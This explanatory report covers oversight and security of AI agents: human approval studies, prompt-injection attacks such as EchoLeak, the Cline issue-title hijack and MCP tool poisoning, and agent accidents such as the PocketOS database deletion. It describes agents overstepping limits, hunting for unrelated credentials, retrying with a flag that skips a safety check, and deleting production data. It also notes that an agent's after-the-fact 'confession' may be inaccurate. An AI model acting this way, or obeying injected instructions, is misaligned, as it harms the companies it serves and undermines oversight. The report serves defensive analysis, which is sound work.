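Three independent experiments from the second half of 2026 give a better idea of how well people catch dangerous actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 proposed actions each, half of them malicious. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the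 file name is ordinary, so nothing in the final request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A second group, which also saw the exact details of the action, approved 43.3%. A third, which saw those details plus the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, arranged so that one sentence stated the combined consequence, such as that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, and approved 24.2%. The overall fall is large, but the difference between the last two groups is uncertain because, after adjustment, it could plausibly be zero. Decisions also took longer, with a median of 33 seconds for the consequence summary and 16 for the ordinary prompt. Approval of legitimate requests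 fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time.

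A second group in Yan's study used a model that let some actions through and passed the rest to the user. The model escalated all seven overreaching actions and three that the task required, but people then approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. Blocking everything the model escalated would have prevented all the overreach, but also stopped three of the 11 actions the user needed. Fewer prompts did not seem to make people more careful. This group answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and blocked slightly less, although ten minutes of supervision is too short to say much about fatigue.

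Some of those approvals were not mistakes from the user's point of view. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Far fewer let it announce publicly that the user was away. Whether the user welcomes an unauthorised action matters less in a company, because an employee may not have the right to approve it.

People also miss defects when they review an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked on six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that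 the work met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programmers who rated themselves advanced fixed 57% of the defects, and self-rated beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Scrutiny seemed to fade quickly in that study. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

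| Study | Reviewers | How common the problems were | Share that people stopped or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of requests | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence summary | 20 volunteers | Half of requests | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
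| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39.4% |

How common the problems were probably explains part of the spread. People miss rare things more often than common ones, as studies of visual search have long shown. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer. These figures do not transfer directly, because reading a command is different from searching an X-ray image. But dangerous actions are surely rarer at work than in the three independent experiments, and staff who expect nothing to be wrong will probably do worse than the volunteers.

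The low stakes bias the results in the opposite direction, since all of these participants were protecting someone else's imaginary data. Based on this evidence, I think the human catch rate at work is somewhere between Anthropic's figure and the independent ones.

### The case for careful review

In its March account, Anthropic called the switch to automatic review "arguably a regression" for anyone who was carefully approving every action. In August, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

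One reason is that the person who gave an instruction knows what they meant by it. The automatic reviewer typically errs by treating a vague request as permission for more than the user intended, whereas a user who sees "overwrite the project's history" can tell immediately whether they meant that. Yan's results suggest that people often approve more than they asked for, but no one has yet compared people and automatic reviewers on the same ambiguous requests.

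The other reason is that the value of a human check depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose that one in every 1,000 changes to a production system would cost the company £500,000, and that an automatic reviewer misses 17% of those. The remaining expected loss is £85 per change. A person who catches half of what the reviewer misses saves an average of £42.50 per change, and one who catches only 5%, roughly the rate in the tester experiment, saves about £4. Half a minute of an engineer's time costs perhaps 50p. If the possible loss is £500 instead, the same check saves between 0.4p and 4p, which is less than it costs.

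Careful review is practical only when few actions need it. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds per approval when they had a consequence summary. At that rate, approving all 420 actions of an overnight run would take almost four hours, but approving only the 20 most consequential would take 11 minutes.

Better displays may help, but they carry risks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how to present an agent's steps to the person checking them. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, a display that helped people find errors faster also increased their false confidence. Watching an agent live is also demanding. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised agents operating a screen avoided manipulative web pages more often, but largely by abandoning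 tasks whenever the agent did something unexpected. Eight of them said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as a result.

### Testing whether an approval is real

A company can check its own reviewers instead of relying on any of these figures. Hsu and colleagues recommend that banks re-examine a sample of decisions and record whether the prompt shows the affected resource and the consequences, in addition to the times, edits and rejections in the approval logs.

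Approval times are informative mainly when they are implausibly short. Longer times are weaker evidence of careful review. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who saw the ordinary prompt took a median of 16 seconds and still approved most of the unsafe requests. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time went into making the repair.

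Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting errors, and the results are easier to interpret than logs because the company knows the right answer. Airports already do this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, required in many countries, that projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners immediately afterwards that the threat was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

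Becker and colleagues also found that planted targets can improve performance as well as measure it. Students searched for a rare letter among similar ones, and they got better at finding the real targets when the researchers added extra known ones. In a follow-up with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. If the retailer's clerks see planted refunds with wrong amounts, they may get better at spotting wrong amounts but not unlawful refusals. A company would need to plant the kinds of error it fears, and keep planting them, since the improvement seems to come from people expecting problems to be more common.

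Planted errors may not be the best use of effort in every setting. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found them no better at improving detection than having two people read each scan. It also takes a fair number of planted errors to estimate one person's catch rate. A clerk who catches 10 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. Pooling results across a team gives a usable figure sooner, and the team's figure is the one a company needs to decide whether an approval step is worth keeping.

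## How does autonomy help attackers?

An attacker who can write text that a company's agent will read may be able to use the agent's access. Autonomy helps the attacker because fewer people see the agent's actions before they take effect. It also tends to bring wider permissions, since an agent working alone needs access to everything the job requires. Researchers have hijacked agents this way many times, but confirmed losses often have a simpler cause. In a 2025 theft that may have affected more than 700 organisations, the attacker used an AI chat tool's stolen credentials rather than tricking the tool.

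### From a planted message to an unwanted action

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives a simple example of prompt injection. A recruiter's system uses a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV, and the model may follow that instruction.

An attack on an agent follows the ordinary agent loop and can end in an action, not just a wrong score:

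1. The attacker puts instructions in something the agent is likely to read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file.
2. The agent reads it during a legitimate job, alongside the user's request.
3. The model treats the planted instructions as part of its job and requests a tool call that carries them out.
4. The harness runs the call with the company's credential, so other systems receive what looks like an authorised request.
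5. The model reads the result and requests further calls if the attack needs them.

The attacker needs no password and no account at the company. For the retailer's refund agent, a complaint form would be enough.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls coining the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can now reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command.

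David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to its user's instructions or by marking outside content as data, but neither method rules attacks out. Filters that look for known attack phrases are less promising, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly.

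David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. A company should plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the company cannot tolerate the risk that remains after its precautions, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

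*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, cites a test by the US standards institute NIST in which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send phishing messages in 48% of the relevant runs, compared with an average of 3% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. NIST counted attempts even when the tools blocked them, and newer models have replaced all three, but the gap suggests that a company's choice of model greatly affects its risk from such attacks.

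### The three-part condition for data theft

An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can send information out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. If any one of the three is missing, the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to receive the data.

Companies can easily overlook some of the ways an agent can leak data. Besides sending an email, an agent can request a web page or load an image, and the request can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. A single email connector can be enough for an attacker to steal data, because it can let the agent read private messages, receive text from strangers and send replies.

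Willison lists 14 products and features that had this kind of weakness before it was named, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent to an attacker. They cannot do the same for a company that combines tools itself, because each tool may be safe until the company connects it to the others.

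The condition applies only to data theft. An attacker who wants the refund agent to pay a false claim doesn't need it to have access to private data or a way to send data out. This kind of attack requires only that the agent reads outside content and can do something the attacker wants.

### What a human checkpoint removes

A person who approves an agent's actions intervenes between steps 3 and 4, after the attacker's planted text has influenced the model but before the harness runs the tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) reports that agents in real use typically rely on such approvals for consequential actions. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, makes read-only tool calls by itself and asks the user to approve others. The paper proposes tracking which data is untrusted, so that an agent needs approval only when it cannot show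 that an action complies with the company's policy.

If no person has to approve an agent's actions, an attacker who has influenced the model can use the company's permissions directly. Human approval doesn't stop every attack, though. If reading never needs approval, an agent may be able to leak data through a web request that the software counts as reading. People also approve many harmful requests, as Hossain and colleagues found.

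An attacker can also plant an instruction long before the harmful action takes place. Some agents save notes for later sessions, and an attacker may be able to plant a false one, such as a record that someone has already approved a new payment address. When an employee asks the agent weeks later to pay a genuine invoice, the agent could send the money to that address, and nothing in the approval prompt would look wrong. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes experiments in which planted memories, once retrieved, led to the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases, but it found no destructive outbreak of this kind in a production system.

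The value of a checkpoint also depends on what the company does after a refusal, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a planted message hijacks the refund agent one time in twenty, and the attacker sends 100 such messages. With no checkpoint, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. If a clerk catches half of the hijacked actions, the chance is still about 92%.

If the retailer investigates the first refusal and shuts the attack down, the chance falls to about 50%, because the outcome then depends almost entirely on whether the clerk approves the first hijacked action. A checkpoint can therefore be more useful for alerting the company to an attack than for blocking individual actions. A company that replaces its clerks with an automatic reviewer could still get that warning by having someone investigate the actions it blocks. David C similarly argues for logging, since attackers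 usually have to refine an attack and their failed tool calls may reveal them.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an early case in which an entire attack could run without any human checkpoint. Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software, and it can access a user's emails and company files. Researchers at the security startup Aim Security spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot and found that an attacker could steal data by sending one email.

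In the attack described in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), an innocent-looking email contained hidden instructions for Copilot, which read the email while scanning the user's messages in the background. Copilot then pulled sensitive data from internal files and concealed where the instructions had come from. The data left in a request that the attacker could observe, and the user did not have to click on anything.

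Requiring approval to send emails or change files would not have stopped this attack, because the attack needed neither action. Copilot met all three parts of Willison's condition even though it mostly reads and answers questions. It has much less autonomy to act than an agent that pays refunds, but it could have leaked far more data.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May and had finished the repair by the time Aim published on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said five months was a very long time for such a fix, but that it took that long partly because the problem was new. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

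Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, and nobody has reported a victim. But customers may have had little way to check. Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's research agent. The stolen data left from the provider's servers, so a customer's own security monitoring could have missed it.

Microsoft has since disclosed further leaks in Copilot. *CVE-2026-42824* describes a flaw that let an unauthorised attacker extract information over a network, and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes another. Microsoft had fully mitigated both, and customers did not need to do anything. It attributes both flaws to a failure to neutralise special elements in input, which may or may not involve planted instructions like EchoLeak's.

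### Confirmed attacks

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent that developers install on their own machines. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the attack to a different agent, which the company had set up two months earlier to sort bug reports on its public GitHub page. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands while reading it.

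The sorting agent could read Cline's code but not change it. However, it shared temporary storage with the nightly release process, which had access to the credentials for publishing new versions. An attacker could therefore hijack the agent through the title of a bug report, tamper with the shared storage and wait for the release process to load the altered data. The agent's narrow permissions did not prevent this, because the release process had broader permissions and used storage the agent could alter.

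Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, and then removed the agent within half an hour. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong one, which left a publishing credential active. Eight days later, an attacker used that credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate agent.

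The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), quoting a blog post by grith.ai, reports about 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines affected may differ. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

Cline describes the harm as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the attacker took no user data. That is a fair description of the outcome, but the attacker could have used the same credential to ship something much worse. Although Cline's slow response and its mistake with the credential contributed heavily, the unattended agent gave the attacker a way in, and Cline has since removed it.

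The theft from customers of Salesloft's Drift was much larger. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, and its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that an attacker used stolen Drift credentials to export large amounts of data from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that might open more systems.

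The attacker also accessed email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Salesforce credentials on 20 August. According to CyberScoop, Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which is an upper estimate of how many had data stolen.

Larsen and colleagues describe a case of stolen credentials that involved no prompt injection. The same theft could have happened through an ordinary cloud service with no AI in it, so whether it counts as an attack on an AI agent depends partly on how the term is defined. Autonomy still matters here because software that runs unattended needs a credential that stays valid when nobody is there to log in. Anyone who steals that credential can use it without the agent.

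In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that had started at Context.ai, which makes an AI office tool. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used access gained there to take over an employee's Google account and then their Vercel account. The attacker then read customers' environment variables, which are settings that programs load when they run. Vercel describes the variables the attacker decrypted as non-sensitive.

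Vercel and Context.ai emphasise different causes. Context.ai's *Security Update* points out that Vercel was not its customer. At least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have permitted. Both accounts can be true, since the attacker needed a credential stolen from Context.ai and broad permissions at Vercel. Trend Micro, a security company, treats the alleged sale of Vercel's data on a criminal forum as unverified.

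Approval prompts could have helped at Cline if a maintainer had read each command before the sorting agent ran it. They would have made no difference with Drift or Vercel, where the attacker used the credentials directly instead of going through an agent. An employee at Vercel had also effectively approved everything in advance.

Prompt injection may become more common in real attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke agents within a ten-day period in July by exploiting the same underlying flaw. Those four attacks were demonstrations, so they do not show how often criminals succeed.

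### The Trajectory Labs test

Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator commissioned by Anthropic, ran the most direct comparison of agents under attack with and without an automatic reviewer. It tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were current on 17 July 2026. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios.

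| Agent and setting | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, automatic review | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Claude models, permission checks off | | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

Automatic review seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with permission checks off, so review had almost nothing left to prevent. The lack of successful attacks on them with review on therefore mainly reflects the models' own resistance, and is weak evidence that Anthropic's reviewer would protect a model that is easier to hijack.

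Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not on any of the models in the results. An attacker who targets a particular company can adapt to the agent that company uses. The test also covered only 72 distinct scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with about 4% of such attacks working.

The comparison between the two developers also has limits. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, which left out the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Both companies have since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these percentages do not measure the products a company would buy today.

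OpenAI's own tests put GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar range. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files and other tool content succeeded, compared with about 0.05% of attacks typed directly by a user. Agents that read outside content are exposed to the more successful type of attack. A company's chance of a breach also depends on how often attackers try and what the agent can reach.

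Willison accepted in response to Anthropic's announcement that automatic review is better than constant approval prompts, but asked for more independent confirmation. Willison's main doubt was about malicious software packages. If a package's instructions include installing a second package as a routine step, the command looks normal even though the code it downloads is harmful.

Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by his account, got past Anthropic's automatic review about 80% of the time. This is consistent with the Trajectory Labs result, because a fixed set of attacks only measures how an agent handles those attacks, while a skilled researcher can keep looking for one that works. Rehberger's approach is closer to the threat facing a company with valuable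 data.

### Accounts, connectors and extensions

A company can also increase its exposure by adding accounts, connectors and extensions that nobody manages, even if it gives its agents no more autonomy. Each agent account has a credential that someone could steal. Kroll, a consultancy that sells help with the problem, warns that many of these credentials never change and that companies often leave them active after retiring an agent. It uses the term "ghost agents" for agents that still have valid access but no owner. Staff can now build agents without help from engineers, so a security team may not know that some accounts exist.

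Misuse of an agent's account can be hard to spot. Kroll describes a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with agents doing 80% to 90% of the work. The agents issued commands through legitimate interfaces, and much of the traffic would have looked routine to a security team. An intruder is even harder to notice when using an agent account that normally makes thousands of requests a night.

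It is unclear how many companies have suffered from poorly managed agents. CIO Dive cites a report by Okta, which sells identity-management software, in which more than half of executives said their organisation had experienced an AI-related security incident or close call in the previous year. That figure combines incidents with near misses and covers all AI, so it is weak evidence about agents. Janet Worthington, an analyst at Forrester, told CIO Dive that clients were giving agents too much freedom for the sake of productivity.

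Connectors add a risk that installing ordinary software does not. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to other programs. Each connector comes with a description of how to use it, which the model reads in full but the user may see only in part. Researchers at Invariant Labs showed that a malicious description could make an agent read secret files and pass their contents along in an apparently harmless request.

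A malicious connector does not need direct access to a company's files, because the agent can fetch them with another tool that the company trusts. A supplier can also show a harmless description when the company approves the connector and change it later. A company that reviews each connector separately, and only once, would miss both problems.

Attackers can reach many companies at once through extensions and skills. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* covers a study in which researchers examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630. A single actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills, and the registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The skills that Sanko and Tian counted, which merely loosen oversight, are far more common.

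An official extension can also be unsafe. In July 2025, an attacker used an overly broad credential to insert instructions into a release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, telling the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Customers had every reason to trust the release, and they avoided damage only because the attacker's syntax error kept the instructions from running.

Malware can start an agent with more autonomy than its user normally allows. In August 2025, attackers tampered with Nx, a widely used set of programming tools, so that it stole credentials from developers' machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the malware also looked for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon and tried to start them with permission checks off, so that they would help find sensitive files. Even developers who normally kept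 approval prompts on would not have seen any.

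## How do agents cause damage when nobody is attacking?

An agent can do serious damage without an attacker, usually in one of two ways. It can overreach, which means it understands the goal but does more than anyone authorised, or it can make an honest mistake about what its action will affect. In the best-documented case, from April 2026, a coding agent seems to have done both when it deleted a small company's live database in nine seconds.

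How much harm an agent does depends largely on its permissions and on whether the company can undo its actions. This is why, after several well-known incidents, some people blamed the AI and others blamed whoever had given it so much access. One widely reported case may not have involved AI at all.

### Overreach and honest mistakes

Anthropic has published some adapted examples from its log of misbehaviour by agents inside the company. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated lines of work) in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those whose names fitted a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

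Another agent ran into a login error and, instead of asking for help, searched settings and files for other credentials. When a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. To get help with a faulty script, an agent prepared to post the script on an outside website, although the user might have considered it confidential.

Each of these actions could have helped with the task, which makes overreach hard to spot. When a tool call fails, the agent may not be able to tell a technical fault from a deliberate restriction. Users generally want it to work around faults, but working around a restriction is overreach.

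An agent makes an honest mistake when it has a fact wrong. It may treat a database as part of a test when other teams also rely on it, or treat a colleague's branch as its own. In an example from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the company's computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, even though that job could have belonged to someone else.

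If a company tells its agents "never change the production system", the rule may restrain an agent that recognises the production system. It won't stop an agent that has mistaken the production system for a test copy, because the rule doesn't forbid changing a test copy.

The two causes often overlap. Anthropic attributes one deletion of shared branches to overreach but also says the agent misinterpreted the instruction. It lists another possible cause, a model pursuing its own goal, but said in March that it did not see this in practice. These examples show what can go wrong, but Anthropic published them without saying how often such incidents occur or what they cost.

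One error can also lead to others. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-aid company Starkey, warns that an agent may make a wrong decision and then take further actions based on it. A person might stop after the first surprising result, but an unattended agent may try to fix it and keep going.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The sequence below comes from the fullest account of the deletion, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

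1. A coding agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for a credential that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its job. PocketOS had created that credential for adding and removing web domains.
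4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the credential and carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared along with it. The whole deletion took nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, but the offices had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

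On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). PocketOS and its customers had still gone through about three days of disruption and emergency work, and Crane does not estimate what this cost.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirms the central facts, including the exact command, but differs from Crane's account on several points.

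| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| The credential | Every Railway credential had full authority | Narrower types existed, but this one had access to the whole account |
| The backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they were deleted too | They looked unavailable after the deletion, and Railway also keeps disaster backups off site |
| The data | Three months of records were missing | Railway recovered everything |
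| What went wrong | Mainly Railway's design, along with Cursor's failed safeguards | The agent misjudged its task, and an old route into Railway's system skipped the usual delay |

Crane wrote before the data was recovered, so Railway's account is the better source on what happened to it. Crane claimed that all of Railway's credentials had full authority. Abdelwahab contradicts this by listing credentials limited to one workspace or one project, but accepts that Railway did not make the right choice obvious.

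However, a narrower credential might not have prevented the deletion. Most of the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a credential works rather than which actions it allows. If PocketOS had needed to manage domains for its production system, a credential limited to that system might still have been able to delete the volume. Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. That delay would have made this deletion reversible.

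Neither account specifies whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. Someone may have approved the command without reading it properly, or the agent may have run it without asking. The case is therefore strong evidence that broad permissions are dangerous, but it reveals little about what happens when a company removes approval prompts.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied with a list of the rules it had broken. This "confession" is the most widely quoted part of the story. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If so, it overreached by deciding to delete anything, then made an honest mistake about what deleting the volume would affect.

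The confession is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. A language model can write a plausible but inaccurate explanation of its earlier actions, and a question that implies blame makes an apology more likely. The agent also admitted to more than the quoted rule supports. It wrote that it had violated "every principle" it was given, but the rule forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, and does not mention databases.

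The confession is more useful as evidence of the agent's instructions, because people can check those separately. Crane found that the rules the agent quoted were consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. So the agent probably had written rules against destructive actions, and they did not stop it.

The deletion almost certainly took place on Friday 24 April 2026, though reports differ on the date. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) dates Crane's post to 25 April, and in that post Crane places the deletion "yesterday afternoon". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page both give 24 April.

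The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists the case under 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery. Its AI-generated summary mentions a 30-hour outage. That figure probably comes from Crane's complaint that, 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible.

### Other reported deletions

A similar accident happened to the engineer Alexey Grigorev, who was using Claude Code to update a website. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish which systems were real. It destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data, when it was supposed to clean up duplicates.

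This was closer to an honest mistake than the PocketOS deletion, because the job did involve deleting things and a person's setup error had made the production system look disposable. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support and later admitted to having "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it handle the changes from start to finish. The case is well confirmed because Grigorev described it publicly and accepted part of the blame.

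Reports from outside software are scarcer and less reliable. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had wiped the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

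An AI agent probably did not delete the Swedish reality TV season. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) presented the claim as disputed from the start. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation later found that human error had caused the deletion and no AI was involved. A backup had also failed, but the raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the series again.

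A named executive's statement outweighs anonymous claims that nobody else has confirmed, even though TV4 has an interest in protecting its production partner and has not published its investigation in detail. The lost edit and the delay are well established, but the case should not count as an accident caused by an agent unless better evidence appears.

Crane also gives a second-hand account of someone who asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete their dissertation, operating system and personal files. The account is plausible but unconfirmed, and Crane repeats it while arguing that Cursor is unsafe. If true, it is a good example of damage from ordinary office work.

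### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times attributed the outage to an AI agent, but Amazon said the cause was user error.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make some changes. Kiro chose to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it, causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

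Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (an incorrect set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It stressed that the outage was small, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and said that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the outage brief but gives no duration to compare with the 13 hours.

In its statements, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources also described unusually broad permissions. The two sides mainly disagree about which of these facts to call the cause.

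Amazon went further in its comments to the Financial Times, calling the outage "not an AI autonomy issue". Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but Amazon did not say whether the engineer approved the deletion or someone had set Kiro to continue without asking. In the first case, an approval prompt failed to prevent the damage, while in the second, Kiro's autonomy contributed to it. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro was set to continue without asking.

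Amazon's response does not settle the question either. It began requiring peer review for access to production systems, which The Decoder finds hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. But a second reviewer is also a sensible fix for badly set permissions, so Amazon might have made the same change after an outage that didn't involve AI.

The newspaper's sources described another outage, involving a different Amazon tool called Q Developer. Amazon replied that this did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", according to The Decoder. Amazon later publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if the incident happened in another part of Amazon. The incident adds little to the evidence because not much else is known about it.

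### Amazon's retail outages

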